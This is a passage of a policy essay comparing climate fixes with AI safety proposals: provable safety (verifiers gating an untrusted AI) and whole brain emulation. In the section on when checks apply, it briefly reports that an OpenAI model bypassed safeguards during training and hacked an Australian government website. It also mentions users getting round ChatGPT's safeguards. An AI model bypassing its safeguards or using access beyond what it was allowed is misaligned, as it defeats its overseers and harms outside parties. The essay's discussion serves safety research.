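The EU's 2040 target is a 90% cut in net emissions from 1990 levels, which allows 10 units for every 100 in 1990. If the EU buys credits for 5 units, its net emissions at home can be 15. If it also removes 5 units, its factories, cars and farms can emit 20, twice as much as a reader might expect from a 90% target.

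Climate Action Tracker's *RESPONSE* (2026) objects that international credits weaken the incentive to cut emissions at home. This is plausible for the five points that credits can supply, but the law caps credits at that level, so they can't replace further domestic cuts. The effect of removals will depend on the detailed rules and on whether companies can count only carbon they have already stored.

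Every two years the European Commission has to review progress, including the level of net removals, and may propose changing the 2040 goal. If removal falls short, the review could lead the EU to cut emissions faster, but it could equally give governments an opportunity to weaken the target.

### Would separate targets help?

A government could set separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal, and forbid counting one toward the other. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, say that separate mandates could help prevent mitigation deterrence while expanding removal. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023), who support removal, offer twelve possible solutions to the same problem in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*.

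Separate targets for emissions and removal prevent a government from using an optimistic removal forecast to justify higher emissions. Suppose a country has a single net target of 10 units and plans to emit 20 and remove 10. If it then forecasts 15 units of removal, it can let emissions rise to 25 and still expect to meet the target. Separate targets of 20 and 10 would rule that out, and would also make a failure to remove carbon visible as a missed target. But they wouldn't make up for that failure. If the country emitted 20 units and removed only 2, its net emissions would be 18 instead of 10 with either kind of target.

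Full protection requires a target for emissions cuts that would be sufficient without any removal. Grant modelled a case in which emissions fell as fast as if removal were impossible, and the world then removed 825 billion tonnes as well. Warming in 2100 was about 1.2°C instead of 1.75°C. The removal added only 20% to the total cost of the path without removal, but that path was already much more expensive than one that relied on removal.

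Strictly separating emissions cuts from carbon removal can also waste money. If eliminating a tonne from aviation costs $500 and someone has already stored a tonne permanently for $200, forbidding the airline to use the stored tonne instead costs $300 and does nothing for the climate. The argument for separation is much stronger when the removal hasn't happened yet. A government could let companies count stored and verified tonnes against a short list of emissions that are difficult to eliminate, while refusing to count future removal. It would then have to resist companies' claims that their own emissions belong on the list.

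The policy's requirement to remove carbon might matter as much as its limit on emissions. Edwards and colleagues report that Microsoft alone bought 82% of the credits from newer removal methods, and that recent changes in the pace of its purchases showed how fragile demand is. A legal requirement would give developers more dependable customers and make governments less likely to end up relying on a removal industry that never got the funding to develop.

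It is uncertain whether separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal would produce stronger cuts in practice. Grant's model assumes that governments meet the targets. But governments would negotiate both targets together, and an oil-producing country could use a large removal target to argue for smaller emissions cuts.

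## Whether the findings apply to provable AI safety

A climate finding applies to AI only if whatever caused it is also present in AI. In the laboratory games, for example, people spent more on prevention when they feared that someone else would gamble on a risky fix, so the result is a poor guide to how people would respond to a fix that threatens nobody. Seven questions help show how far the comparison between climate and AI holds.

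### A checklist for comparing AI with climate

| Question | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is the costly precaution? | Emissions cuts | Mandatory rules, slower development or pauses |
| Who decides on it? | Nearly 200 governments, many companies and billions of consumers | Largely a few companies and governments |
| Does the fix replace the precaution or add to it? | Carbon removal can replace some cuts; reflecting sunlight leaves the oceans acidifying | It varies: a safety proof might replace a pause, but companies may need a rule to make them use it |
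| How certain does the fix sound? | Usually uncertain, and often risky | "Provable" or "guaranteed" in one case, speculative in others |
| Can anyone measure delivery? | Yes, in tonnes or degrees | Only in part, because safety has no agreed unit |
| Can people reverse a failure? | Often, though slowly; some damage is permanent | Sometimes; losing control of a very capable system might be permanent |
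| Who gains from the promise? | Fossil fuel companies and sellers of the fix | AI developers, and researchers who need funding |

The pace of AI depends largely on the few companies that build the most capable systems and the few governments that could restrain them. Participants in a roundtable on AI and cybersecurity run by FAS (2026), an American science policy group, observed that private companies hold the advanced capabilities, while oversight falls largely to public bodies that lack resources. The head of an AI company can postpone a new system without asking the public, whereas a carbon tax needs politicians who think voters will accept it. Survey experiments are therefore less informative about AI than about climate, although public opinion still affects whether legislators pass mandatory rules. Studies of companies and negotiators are more relevant to AI, but they are the weaker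 part of the climate evidence.

Average effects also matter less when only a few companies make the decisions. If a promised fix leads one airline in a hundred to drop its emissions plans, total emissions barely change. But if it leads one of five leading AI developers to skip a precaution, the other four may feel they have to do the same to keep up.

Climate damage builds up gradually, so governments can tighten emissions cuts when they notice a shortfall. With AI, they might not get the chance. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, and expects the answers to those questions to come too late. Other researchers put the risk far lower. But, as in the toy model, even a modest chance of permanent loss can make trusting a doubtful fix much worse than ignoring it.

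The motives of AI companies are harder to judge than those of oil companies. Janků, Reddel and colleagues, in *We have no science of safe AI*, criticise "safety-washing", or passing off more capable AI as safer AI. But developers can also gain from warnings. A leading AI developer might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, whereas an oil company rarely profits from a stricter limit on emissions. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that a recent warning by the AI company Anthropic should be taken seriously, but not used as cover for entrenching American AI companies.

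### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build provable safety from three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the system took a given action.
- A safety specification states, also in mathematical form, which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system against the other two and returns a guarantee, ideally a proof that anyone can inspect.

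The AI system can remain a black box. In the simplest arrangement, it proposes an action, which goes ahead only if the verifier finds that the predicted outcome meets the specification. Even an untrustworthy system could write the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

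Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim in *Provably safe systems*, that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They want to build proof-checking into hardware, so that computer chips would run only programs that carry a proof of their own compliance, and DNA synthesis machines would make only designs that carry one. They argue that however intelligent an AI system becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

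The main argument for this approach is that testing can miss serious faults. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They take encouragement from civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

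Their definition of a guarantee is broader than the usual one. It includes a proof that a system will never break the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it will, and even an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computing power.

### What a proof covers, in a small case

Suppose an AI system controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank. People draw off unpredictable amounts, and the gauge may be wrong by up to 2 litres.

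- **Specification:** the tank never holds more than 100 litres.
- **World model:** each minute, the level rises by the amount the system adds and falls by whatever people take, which may be nothing. The true level is at most 2 litres above the gauge reading.
- **Rule that the verifier enforces:** the system may add water only if the gauge reading, plus the water added, plus 2, comes to no more than 100. Otherwise it adds none.

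If the system adds water, the new level is at most the reading plus 2 plus the amount added, and the rule keeps that total to 100 or less. If it adds none, the level can't rise. This proves that a tank that starts at or below 100 litres never exceeds that level, whatever the AI system proposes and however little water people use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, by checking the specification against a range of things people might do instead of predicting which they will choose.

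Now suppose the gauge sticks and reads 6 litres too low. When the tank holds 98 litres, the gauge shows 92, so the rule permits another 6 litres and the level can reach 104. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the gauge is accurate to within 2 litres no longer holds.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the gauge or another assumption has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each minute, the guaranteed probability is about 99.9% for one day but only 59% for a year.

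To guarantee a 99.9% chance of no failure over a year, the chance of failure would have to be below about two in a billion per minute. To establish this from experience with the usual 95% confidence, an engineer would need about 3,000 years of faultless operation, or one faultless year with 3,000 identical tanks. The proof makes it unnecessary to test whether the AI system's commands would overfill the tank, but the equipment still needs testing.

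The specification has gaps too. The system could satisfy it by never adding water, which would leave everyone with an empty tank. An engineer could add a minimum level, and then a limit on contamination, but the proof can't show whether the requirements are complete.

### The state of the work in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme on provable safety, Safeguarded AI. Amin and Wichers mention in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA also funds an experiment in blocking sunlight, so the same agency is paying for research into both kinds of fix.

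On an early version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA said its goal was to usher in "a new era for AI safety". The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with defences against cyberattacks.

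ARIA had already made another large change in late 2025, when it dropped a planned machine-learning effort and moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the required abilities soon. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. It also acknowledges that rapid progress disproved a hypothesis behind the earlier plan, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

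ARIA's latest *Safeguarded AI* page announces eight projects worth £22 million. They will test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA opened a further call for proposals in September 2026, though it may fund nothing in a given round. The programme ends in 2027.

This narrower aim has a good precedent. A programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency, showed that software with proofs of correctness could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. But large systems are hard to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that people needed "gargantuan effort" to build and verify entire operating systems. Chip designers have a similar problem, and commonly prove small parts of a design correct while relying on simulation for the whole.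 AI may reduce the effort considerably, and ARIA's new projects are meant to find out whether it can.

Proofs about systems that learn and act in a changing world are further away. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which researchers extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network, turned it into ordinary code and proved that it worked for all numbers. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents as a "vision" a world model that an AI agent could both learn and verify, supported by partial results such as learned models whose error researchers can measure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists specification and verification as research priorities.

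ARIA's change of plan is the nearest equivalent to the gap between planned and delivered carbon removal, although nobody can express it as a percentage. Anyone who in 2024 was counting on international agreement about gatekeepers had reason to reconsider within about two years. Although the mathematics had not failed, AI had advanced faster than expected and the agreement had not come.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

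Programs run according to exact rules that people wrote, but Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, it would be very difficult to collect data about starting conditions accurate enough to derive strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. Engineers have understood these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of proof have mostly dismissed them.

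Biology is the hardest case for provable safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems that design molecules to reject any molecule that lacks a proof of safety for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared asking for such a guarantee to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to discover by observation.

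An older objection, raised by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when scientists next revise the theory. This seems less pressing. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can forbid taking a system outside those conditions.

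They also give three more general replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, as in the tank calculation, so that a poor model produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. If the world is predictable enough for an AI system to carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must also be possible to model accurately. Every other method of making AI safe also depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes its assumptions explicit.

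The argument about dangerous plans is weaker than it looks. An AI system could do great harm with a partial model that covers only one way of causing it. That model would be useless for proving that no harm will occur, because the proof has to rule out every way. The argument about assumptions is a good reply to people who would rely on testing alone. It has less force against people who want slower development, because nobody has to predict the behaviour of a system that does not exist. However, a pause also rests on an uncertain assumption, that everyone will observe it.

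Omohundro, in a reply to Dickson under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expected that over the next decade people would face much more powerful adversaries and AI systems would become much better at mathematics. Since then AI has progressed faster than ARIA expected, which supports his forecast. But better mathematics mainly makes proofs easier to find. It can't replace missing measurements of cells or show how people will respond to a chatbot's advice. Omohundro's reply is therefore strongest for software, where engineers can know the rules exactly, and weakest for biology and human society.

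### Writing down what "safe" means

Some specifications are easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example that nobody should be able to access a computer without valid credentials. Preventing such break-ins would be very useful, although this specification wouldn't stop a thief with a stolen password, because those credentials are valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice to show how difficult other specifications can be. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the verifier would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

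One solution is to specify something narrower. In automated medical research, for example, a specification could limit how dangerous the proposed molecules may be without defining harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications together, in case one is inadequate. These methods should work better for specialised products than for general-purpose assistants, which can affect people in far more ways.

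Specifications also contain political choices, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave that to collective deliberation. Ammann treats it as an open problem, along with how a regulator could be confident that a proof applies to the system a company is selling. She expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions. People will have to examine those with particular care.

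### A proof as a condition of permission

The leading proponents of provable safety do not present it as a reason to relax other precautions. Tegmark and Omohundro want a system like the one for medicines, in which a company must show that a drug meets safety standards before selling it. Under their proposal, the law would require providers of powerful chips to block programs that lack a proof. They add that controlling the chip supply could limit how fast the most advanced AI develops. In his talk, Tegmark said that human-level general AI without at least quantitative safety bounds "should be illegal".

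Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to bear the burden of demonstrating safety. They warn that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world adopts them. Dalrymple went further in January 2026, telling the Guardian that governments cannot assume advanced AI is reliable, because the science needed to ensure reliability was "not likely to materialise in time" (quoted in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*). He wanted governments to control and mitigate the harm instead.

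These demands make provable safety different from the climate fixes. Particles in the stratosphere would cool the planet whether or not any country cut its emissions. A safety proof protects the public only if companies have to produce one and can't release a system that fails. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software could compete commercially as a substitute for generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, but if Hatfield-Dodds is right, companies will have little reason to adopt the fix unless a law requires it.

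A strict requirement for proof would amount to a pause. If a government banned any system without a proof, and nobody could produce a suitable one for ten years, development for release would stop for that long. The government would then come under pressure to accept a weaker proof. For example, it might approve a general-purpose assistant because its developer had proved that the software controlling access to it had no security flaws. That proof could be correct but provide almost no information about what the assistant would do.

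When the check happens also matters. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. A rule that applied only at product release would not have covered this, but the in-chip checks Tegmark and Omohundro propose could in principle apply during training too.

### What the climate findings predict

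Balanced information about provable safety would probably not reduce public support for mandatory rules or a pause by much. The best experiments on solar geoengineering and carbon removal found little or no such effect, even though both fixes could plausibly replace some emissions cuts. Explaining the tank example, including the faulty gauge, would give people little reason to think that AI no longer needed rules.

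This prediction is less certain than the climate findings. News of solar geoengineering seems to have alarmed some people, but hardly anyone is alarmed by a mathematical check on software, so provable safety is more like carbon removal, or the green energy nudge that drew support away from a carbon tax. If legislators offered mandatory proofs as a milder alternative to a pause, support for the pause could fall for the same reason.

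The word "provable" is a greater concern because it sounds like a claim of certainty. Greater certainty weakened the costly precaution in the laboratory games, and optimistic wording did the same in the surveys. People who hear that AI will be provably safe may therefore see less need for rules or pauses.

How much people would overestimate the protection from a safety proof depends on what the proof covers. Suppose that verified software prevents 40% of the ways in which AI could cause a disaster, that each way is equally likely, and that the assumptions behind the proofs have a 90% chance of holding. A sensible planner would count on a 36% reduction in risk. Someone who takes "provably safe" to mean that the risk is gone would count on nearly three times that reduction.

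### Weak points in the argument about certainty

Players in the games could trust the stated odds, but people who read that an AI system is provably safe may doubt the claim, because whoever makes it may want to sell the system. Strong claims can even backfire. Americans who read that direct air capture was "essential" supported it less than those who read no such claim. So the word "provable" might make some people more suspicious of AI companies.

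A proof that covers a powerful general-purpose system is also still a research goal, and people may respond less to a distant promise than players in the games did to a fix they could use immediately. Modellers' reliance on distant carbon removal casts some doubt on this, but they could assign removal a quantity and a price in their models. Nobody can yet do that for provable safety in an official plan, so a similar accounting error is less likely.

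Another difference could make the promise of a fix weaken precaution more in AI. In the games, fear of others using the technology probably raised contributions and so countered any reassurance. People have little to fear from a neighbour's use of provable safety, so that fear might not be there to offset the reassurance.

The effect may also differ between precautions. Learning that proofs are possible could make people less willing to accept an indefinite pause but more willing to require proofs by law. An experiment that combined support for both policies into one score could then find no change, even if people had changed their minds about each. The shift would be harmful if the legal requirement were too lax to protect people as well as the pause would.

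The most likely mistake for company executives and regulators is to accept a narrow proof as evidence of general safety. Some companies repaired their reputations with low-quality carbon credits. An AI developer could similarly gain public trust by advertising a proof about one component, even if the rest of the system was unsafe. Customers and legislators might not know what the proof left out, although the developer's engineers would.

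More exact wording could help, as it seemed to in the nudge experiments when people were told that the nudge's effect was small. A developer could say it has proved that a firewall admits only authorised traffic if the hardware works as specified, instead of calling the firewall provably safe. ARIA already words part of its promise carefully. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) says a proof shows that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification", and presents better cybersecurity as shrinking only part of what attackers can exploit.

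### Future guarantees as a reason to wait

Critics fear that ministers or companies will oppose safety rules by arguing that future guarantees will soon make the rules unnecessary. British government statements in 2026 offered a milder kind of reassurance. In February the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that more than £27 million was available for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on".

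Narayan expected research to encourage people to use AI, which is reasonable if their trust depends on the results. But if announcing research is enough to raise trust, people will start relying on AI before anyone knows whether the research has succeeded. Narayan was not arguing that rules should wait, however, and alignment research covers far more than mathematical guarantees.

In October the UK government came under pressure to regulate AI after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. It outlined plans to spend another £120 million on its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release, and £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Testing models is a precaution, and a government can fund it while preparing new laws. The spending would be evidence that a technical fix had displaced regulation only if records showed that ministers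 had considered a stricter rule and dropped it because they expected the research to succeed.

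## Whether the findings apply to brain emulation

Supporters of provable safety accept that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI system and would surround it with checks. Supporters of brain emulation would instead run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, because people already know how to live with human minds.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a technical roadmap. Participants in the Oxford workshop behind it avoided discussing the social consequences, according to *Brain emulation roadmap*. The claim that emulation could make AI safe therefore comes mainly from other work.

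### Why a copied brain might be safer

The simplest claim is that human-like minds should arrive before other advanced AI because they are easier to trust. A faithful copy of a decent person would share that person's values, and nobody would have to write those values down. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished emulation would be a mostly safe form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

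Another hope is that many copies of a trusted, emulated safety researcher could work on making AI safe. A more ambitious proposal is to improve an emulated person step by step, so that people keep pace with machines. Some people propose only to study an emulation as a working example of human values.

Nick Bostrom weighed such arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he listed human motives among the possible advantages of emulation. Max Schons, who led a recent review of the field, says in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that he first hoped transferring human thought and behaviour into AI would align it with human values, but that the speed of AI development has made him less certain. He now gives more weight to the benefits for medicine and neuroscience.

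All these hopes depend on the difference between an emulation and an imitation, because the reason to trust a copied person applies only to an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would work through the same internal causes as the brain, so it would either recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

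### How far the work has come

To build an emulation, researchers have to scan the brain's wiring, work out how each neuron behaves, run the resulting model on a computer, and check it against the living animal. The figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

| Task | Worm, fish larva or fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the wiring | Complete for the worm and the fly | About 0.2% of the brain | About a millionth of the brain |
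| Record neurons at work | About half of the worm's neurons; about 80% of the fish larva's brain | Up to 1 million of 70 million neurons | Very small areas, in patients |
| Run a model | Whole fly brain, with simplified neurons | Regions such as a column of 50,000 neurons | All 86 billion neurons, simplified and with guessed wiring |
| Check the result | A few behaviours and patterns of activity | No complete model to check | No complete model to check |

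Scanning has improved fastest. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for about $1 billion would require lowering the cost to one cent per neuron. Software that traces neurons automatically has already cut human checking about 80-fold, so a large further fall in cost is plausible.

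Recording is harder because the brain has to be alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect nobody will be able to record every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer how human neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which they cannot yet do even in small animals.

The largest brain simulation so far shows that computing power alone proves little. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. They had guessed the connections between neurons from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

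### Why a fly's wiring diagram is not a fly

Suppose a diagram shows that neuron A connects to neuron B both directly and through neuron C. If C excites B, a signal from A makes B fire strongly. If C inhibits B, the same signal may make B fire once and fall silent, even though the diagram is the same. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all existing maps, show where neurons touch but reveal little of the chemistry that determines what happens there.

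The fruit fly is the best real example of brain emulation, because researchers have mapped all of its roughly 140,000 neurons. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the map to build a model in which each neuron's activity depended on its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether they excited or inhibited it. When the group fed simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons, the model reproduced activity linked to feeding. It also reproduced activity linked to grooming. But the group kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

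In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. According to Carboncopies, a non-profit that supports emulation research, the company's chief executive seemed to confirm online that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly called the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

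*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes how neuroscientists objected that Eon had combined existing models of the brain and body, and asked how the brain could control the body without a modelled spinal cord. Kenneth Hayworth, one of the company's advisers, said he had warned it not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Carboncopies wants the field to agree on what would count as success. Without such a standard, outsiders have no simple way to check a company's claim of success, whereas stored carbon dioxide can at least be measured.

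Emulations would also need to learn. Most existing models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they can respond for seconds or minutes but can't form memories. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats the rules by which neurons change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty. Drugs, stress and small genetic differences affect those rules in living people. An emulation that got the rules slightly wrong might remain coherent while its personality drifted. An emulated researcher whose judgement changed after a week would no longer be the person others had decided to trust.

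### Arriving too late, at $40,000 an hour

Schons thinks a good model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. His optimistic date for a human brain emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and he allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people. It would therefore not be a copy of one person whose character others could vouch for, which removes one reason to trust it.

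The memo puts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, well before Schons's dates for emulation. AGI could speed up the remaining work, but lab-grown neurons would still take one to three months to mature before each round of experiments, and researchers would want to test a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. The memo estimates the remaining work would take six months if nearly everything went right, and probably more than a year.

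Cost is a problem for the plan to employ emulated researchers. The memo estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 advanced AI chips, at roughly $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, an hour's worth of work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior employee. These figures are rough and, according to the memo, were produced with extensive help from an AI model. One estimate of the brain's needs suggests that the same mind could run on a thousandth of the computing power, which would lower the price to about $40 an hour at normal speed. Emulated researchers would then be cheaper than living ones, but they would still have to compete with AI systems that had become cheaper too.

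### Partial success and copied minds

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research is dangerous because it will probably stop partway. Anyone who comes close to emulating a whole brain must already know how to reproduce some of its important processes, such as how neurons learn. AI developers could use those processes without the rest of the human mind. Machine learning might fill the gaps in an emulation, but the result would be less human, which would weaken the reason for trusting it.

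Such parts have attracted commercial interest. The start-up Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes one of the company's neuroscientists as wanting to collect data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that some brain mapping would help safety more than it helped AI developers. The commenter distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn from those that produce innate drives such as compassion. AI developers can build powerful systems without understanding compassion, but people trying to give AI good motives might benefit from knowing how compassion works. The author replies that AI safety researchers have often promised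 a large gain in safety for a small acceleration of AI, with bad results. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that this particular research would fail.

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day on average. The article's warning could still be right, because the average can be small when most projects achieve little, even if a project that nearly succeeded would do great harm. Most of the safety benefit also comes from projects that succeed, so supporters can't rely on likely failure to dismiss the danger but assume success when they estimate the benefit.

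A complete emulation would have dangers of its own. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought that emulation could destabilise international politics if computing time is easy to steal, and they favoured developing the technology openly if the computers running emulations can be kept secure. The AI break-in at an Australian government website, mentioned earlier, is a reason to doubt that they can be. The memo adds that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances, and that researchers can inspect and test AI systems more thoroughly than they could an emulated brain.

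Bostrom objects that emulation might mean living through two dangerous transitions instead of one, because people or emulations would probably go on to build other advanced AI. Suppose building that AI directly carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and introducing emulations first carries a 10% risk. Emulations then lower the total risk only if they reduce the later risk from AI to below about 11%, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 is roughly 0.2. Supporters can reply that emulated safety researchers might bring it below that level. If AI comes first, as predicted in the memo, those researchers would arrive too late to do so.

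### The checklist applied to emulation

| Question | Brain emulation |
|---|---|
| What is the costly precaution? | Rules, slower development or a pause, probably a long one |
| Who decides on it? | AI companies and governments, not the few hundred people working on emulation |
| Does the fix replace the precaution or add to it? | It mostly depends on the precaution, because emulation needs time to arrive |
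| How certain does the fix sound? | Speculative, and probably disturbing to many people |
| Can anyone measure delivery? | Partly: researchers can count mapped neurons but have no agreed test of a faithful copy |
| Can people reverse a failure? | Often not: scanning destroys the brain, and stolen copies could spread |
| Who gains from the promise? | Emulation researchers and start-ups, and AI developers who want methods taken from the brain |

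The third answer distinguishes emulation from most climate fixes. Carbon removal can replace some emissions cuts, but according to the memo, the case for emulation is strong only if governments recognise the danger of further AI development and agree on a global pause. If so, supporters of emulation have a reason to campaign for a pause. Someone could still support emulation and oppose a pause, but they would have to explain how emulation would be ready in time without one.

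In the laboratory games, people cut back on prevention when the fix was effective and certain. Emulation is neither, so people who hear a fair account of it probably won't become very complacent. They may also find being copied into a computer at least as strange as putting particles in the stratosphere, an idea that seems to have worried some readers more than it reassured them. But no experiment has tested whether emulation makes people complacent, and a headline announcing an "uploaded" fly could make it seem more effective and certain than it is.

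Carbon removal is the closest climate parallel, because climate plans included it decades before anyone could deliver it. But carbon dioxide emitted today can still be removed in 2070, so late removal repairs some of the damage. An emulation that arrives after people have lost control of an AI system may repair nothing. If anyone were counting on late emulation, that would be a worse bet than counting on late removal.

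### Whether anyone is relying on it

There is no documented case here of a government, company or funder relaxing precautions because it expects emulation. Schons doesn't describe one, and neither do the memo and the article, though an example would have strengthened their case against emulation research. Their objections are that the money would do more good elsewhere and that partial results would speed up AI. Companies and funders make some of these decisions in private, so some may be relying on emulation, but without an example, the claim that emulation has weakened precaution is only a hypothesis.

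Reliance on the promise of brain emulation would leave evidence in plans and records. A government's plan might allow riskier AI systems in 2030 on the assumption that emulated people would supervise them by 2045. Minutes might show that officials dropped a proposed pause after a briefing on emulation. A company might use the promise to argue for delaying precautions. The commenter who defended brain mapping complains that developers of new kinds of AI already present their work as safer than today's language models. A company developing AI from brain research could do the same.

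On the memo's figures, the prospect of brain emulation would justify almost no relaxation of other precautions. The memo gives about a 1% chance that emulations are useful for safety and that the world also agrees on a pause. It generously assumes that, in that case, having emulations before the pause collapses would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The expected reduction is therefore at most 0.1 points. A supporter who put the chance at 20% would get an expected reduction of 2 points, but would need a reason to expect both a faster emulation programme and a lasting pause.

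### Whether the money is well spent

A funder can waste money on emulation without weakening any precaution. The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by about a week and a half and reduce existential risk by about three in a million. It concludes that investing $10 million might be worthwhile for safety, but investing $1 billion probably would not be. The first few million dollars would achieve more per dollar than later spending, which would mostly duplicate work that AGI could do better.

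That calculation covers only safety during the arrival of advanced AI. A research council might reasonably fund the same brain maps to study mental illness or test treatments, and the doubts about timing in the memo would hardly matter for those purposes.

Talent is scarcer than money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, or at most about 5,000 including related fields. If a funder persuaded 50 AI safety researchers to join them, emulation would crowd out other safety work even without any change in the rules. Recruiting 50 people from ordinary neuroscience would not have this effect.

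## How to test the effect in AI

No one appears to have published an experiment on whether reading about provable safety or brain emulation changes people's support for AI rules or a pause. Researchers have measured how people respond to other reassuring news about AI, and theorists have worked out when better safety would lead developers to take more risk.

### What researchers have measured

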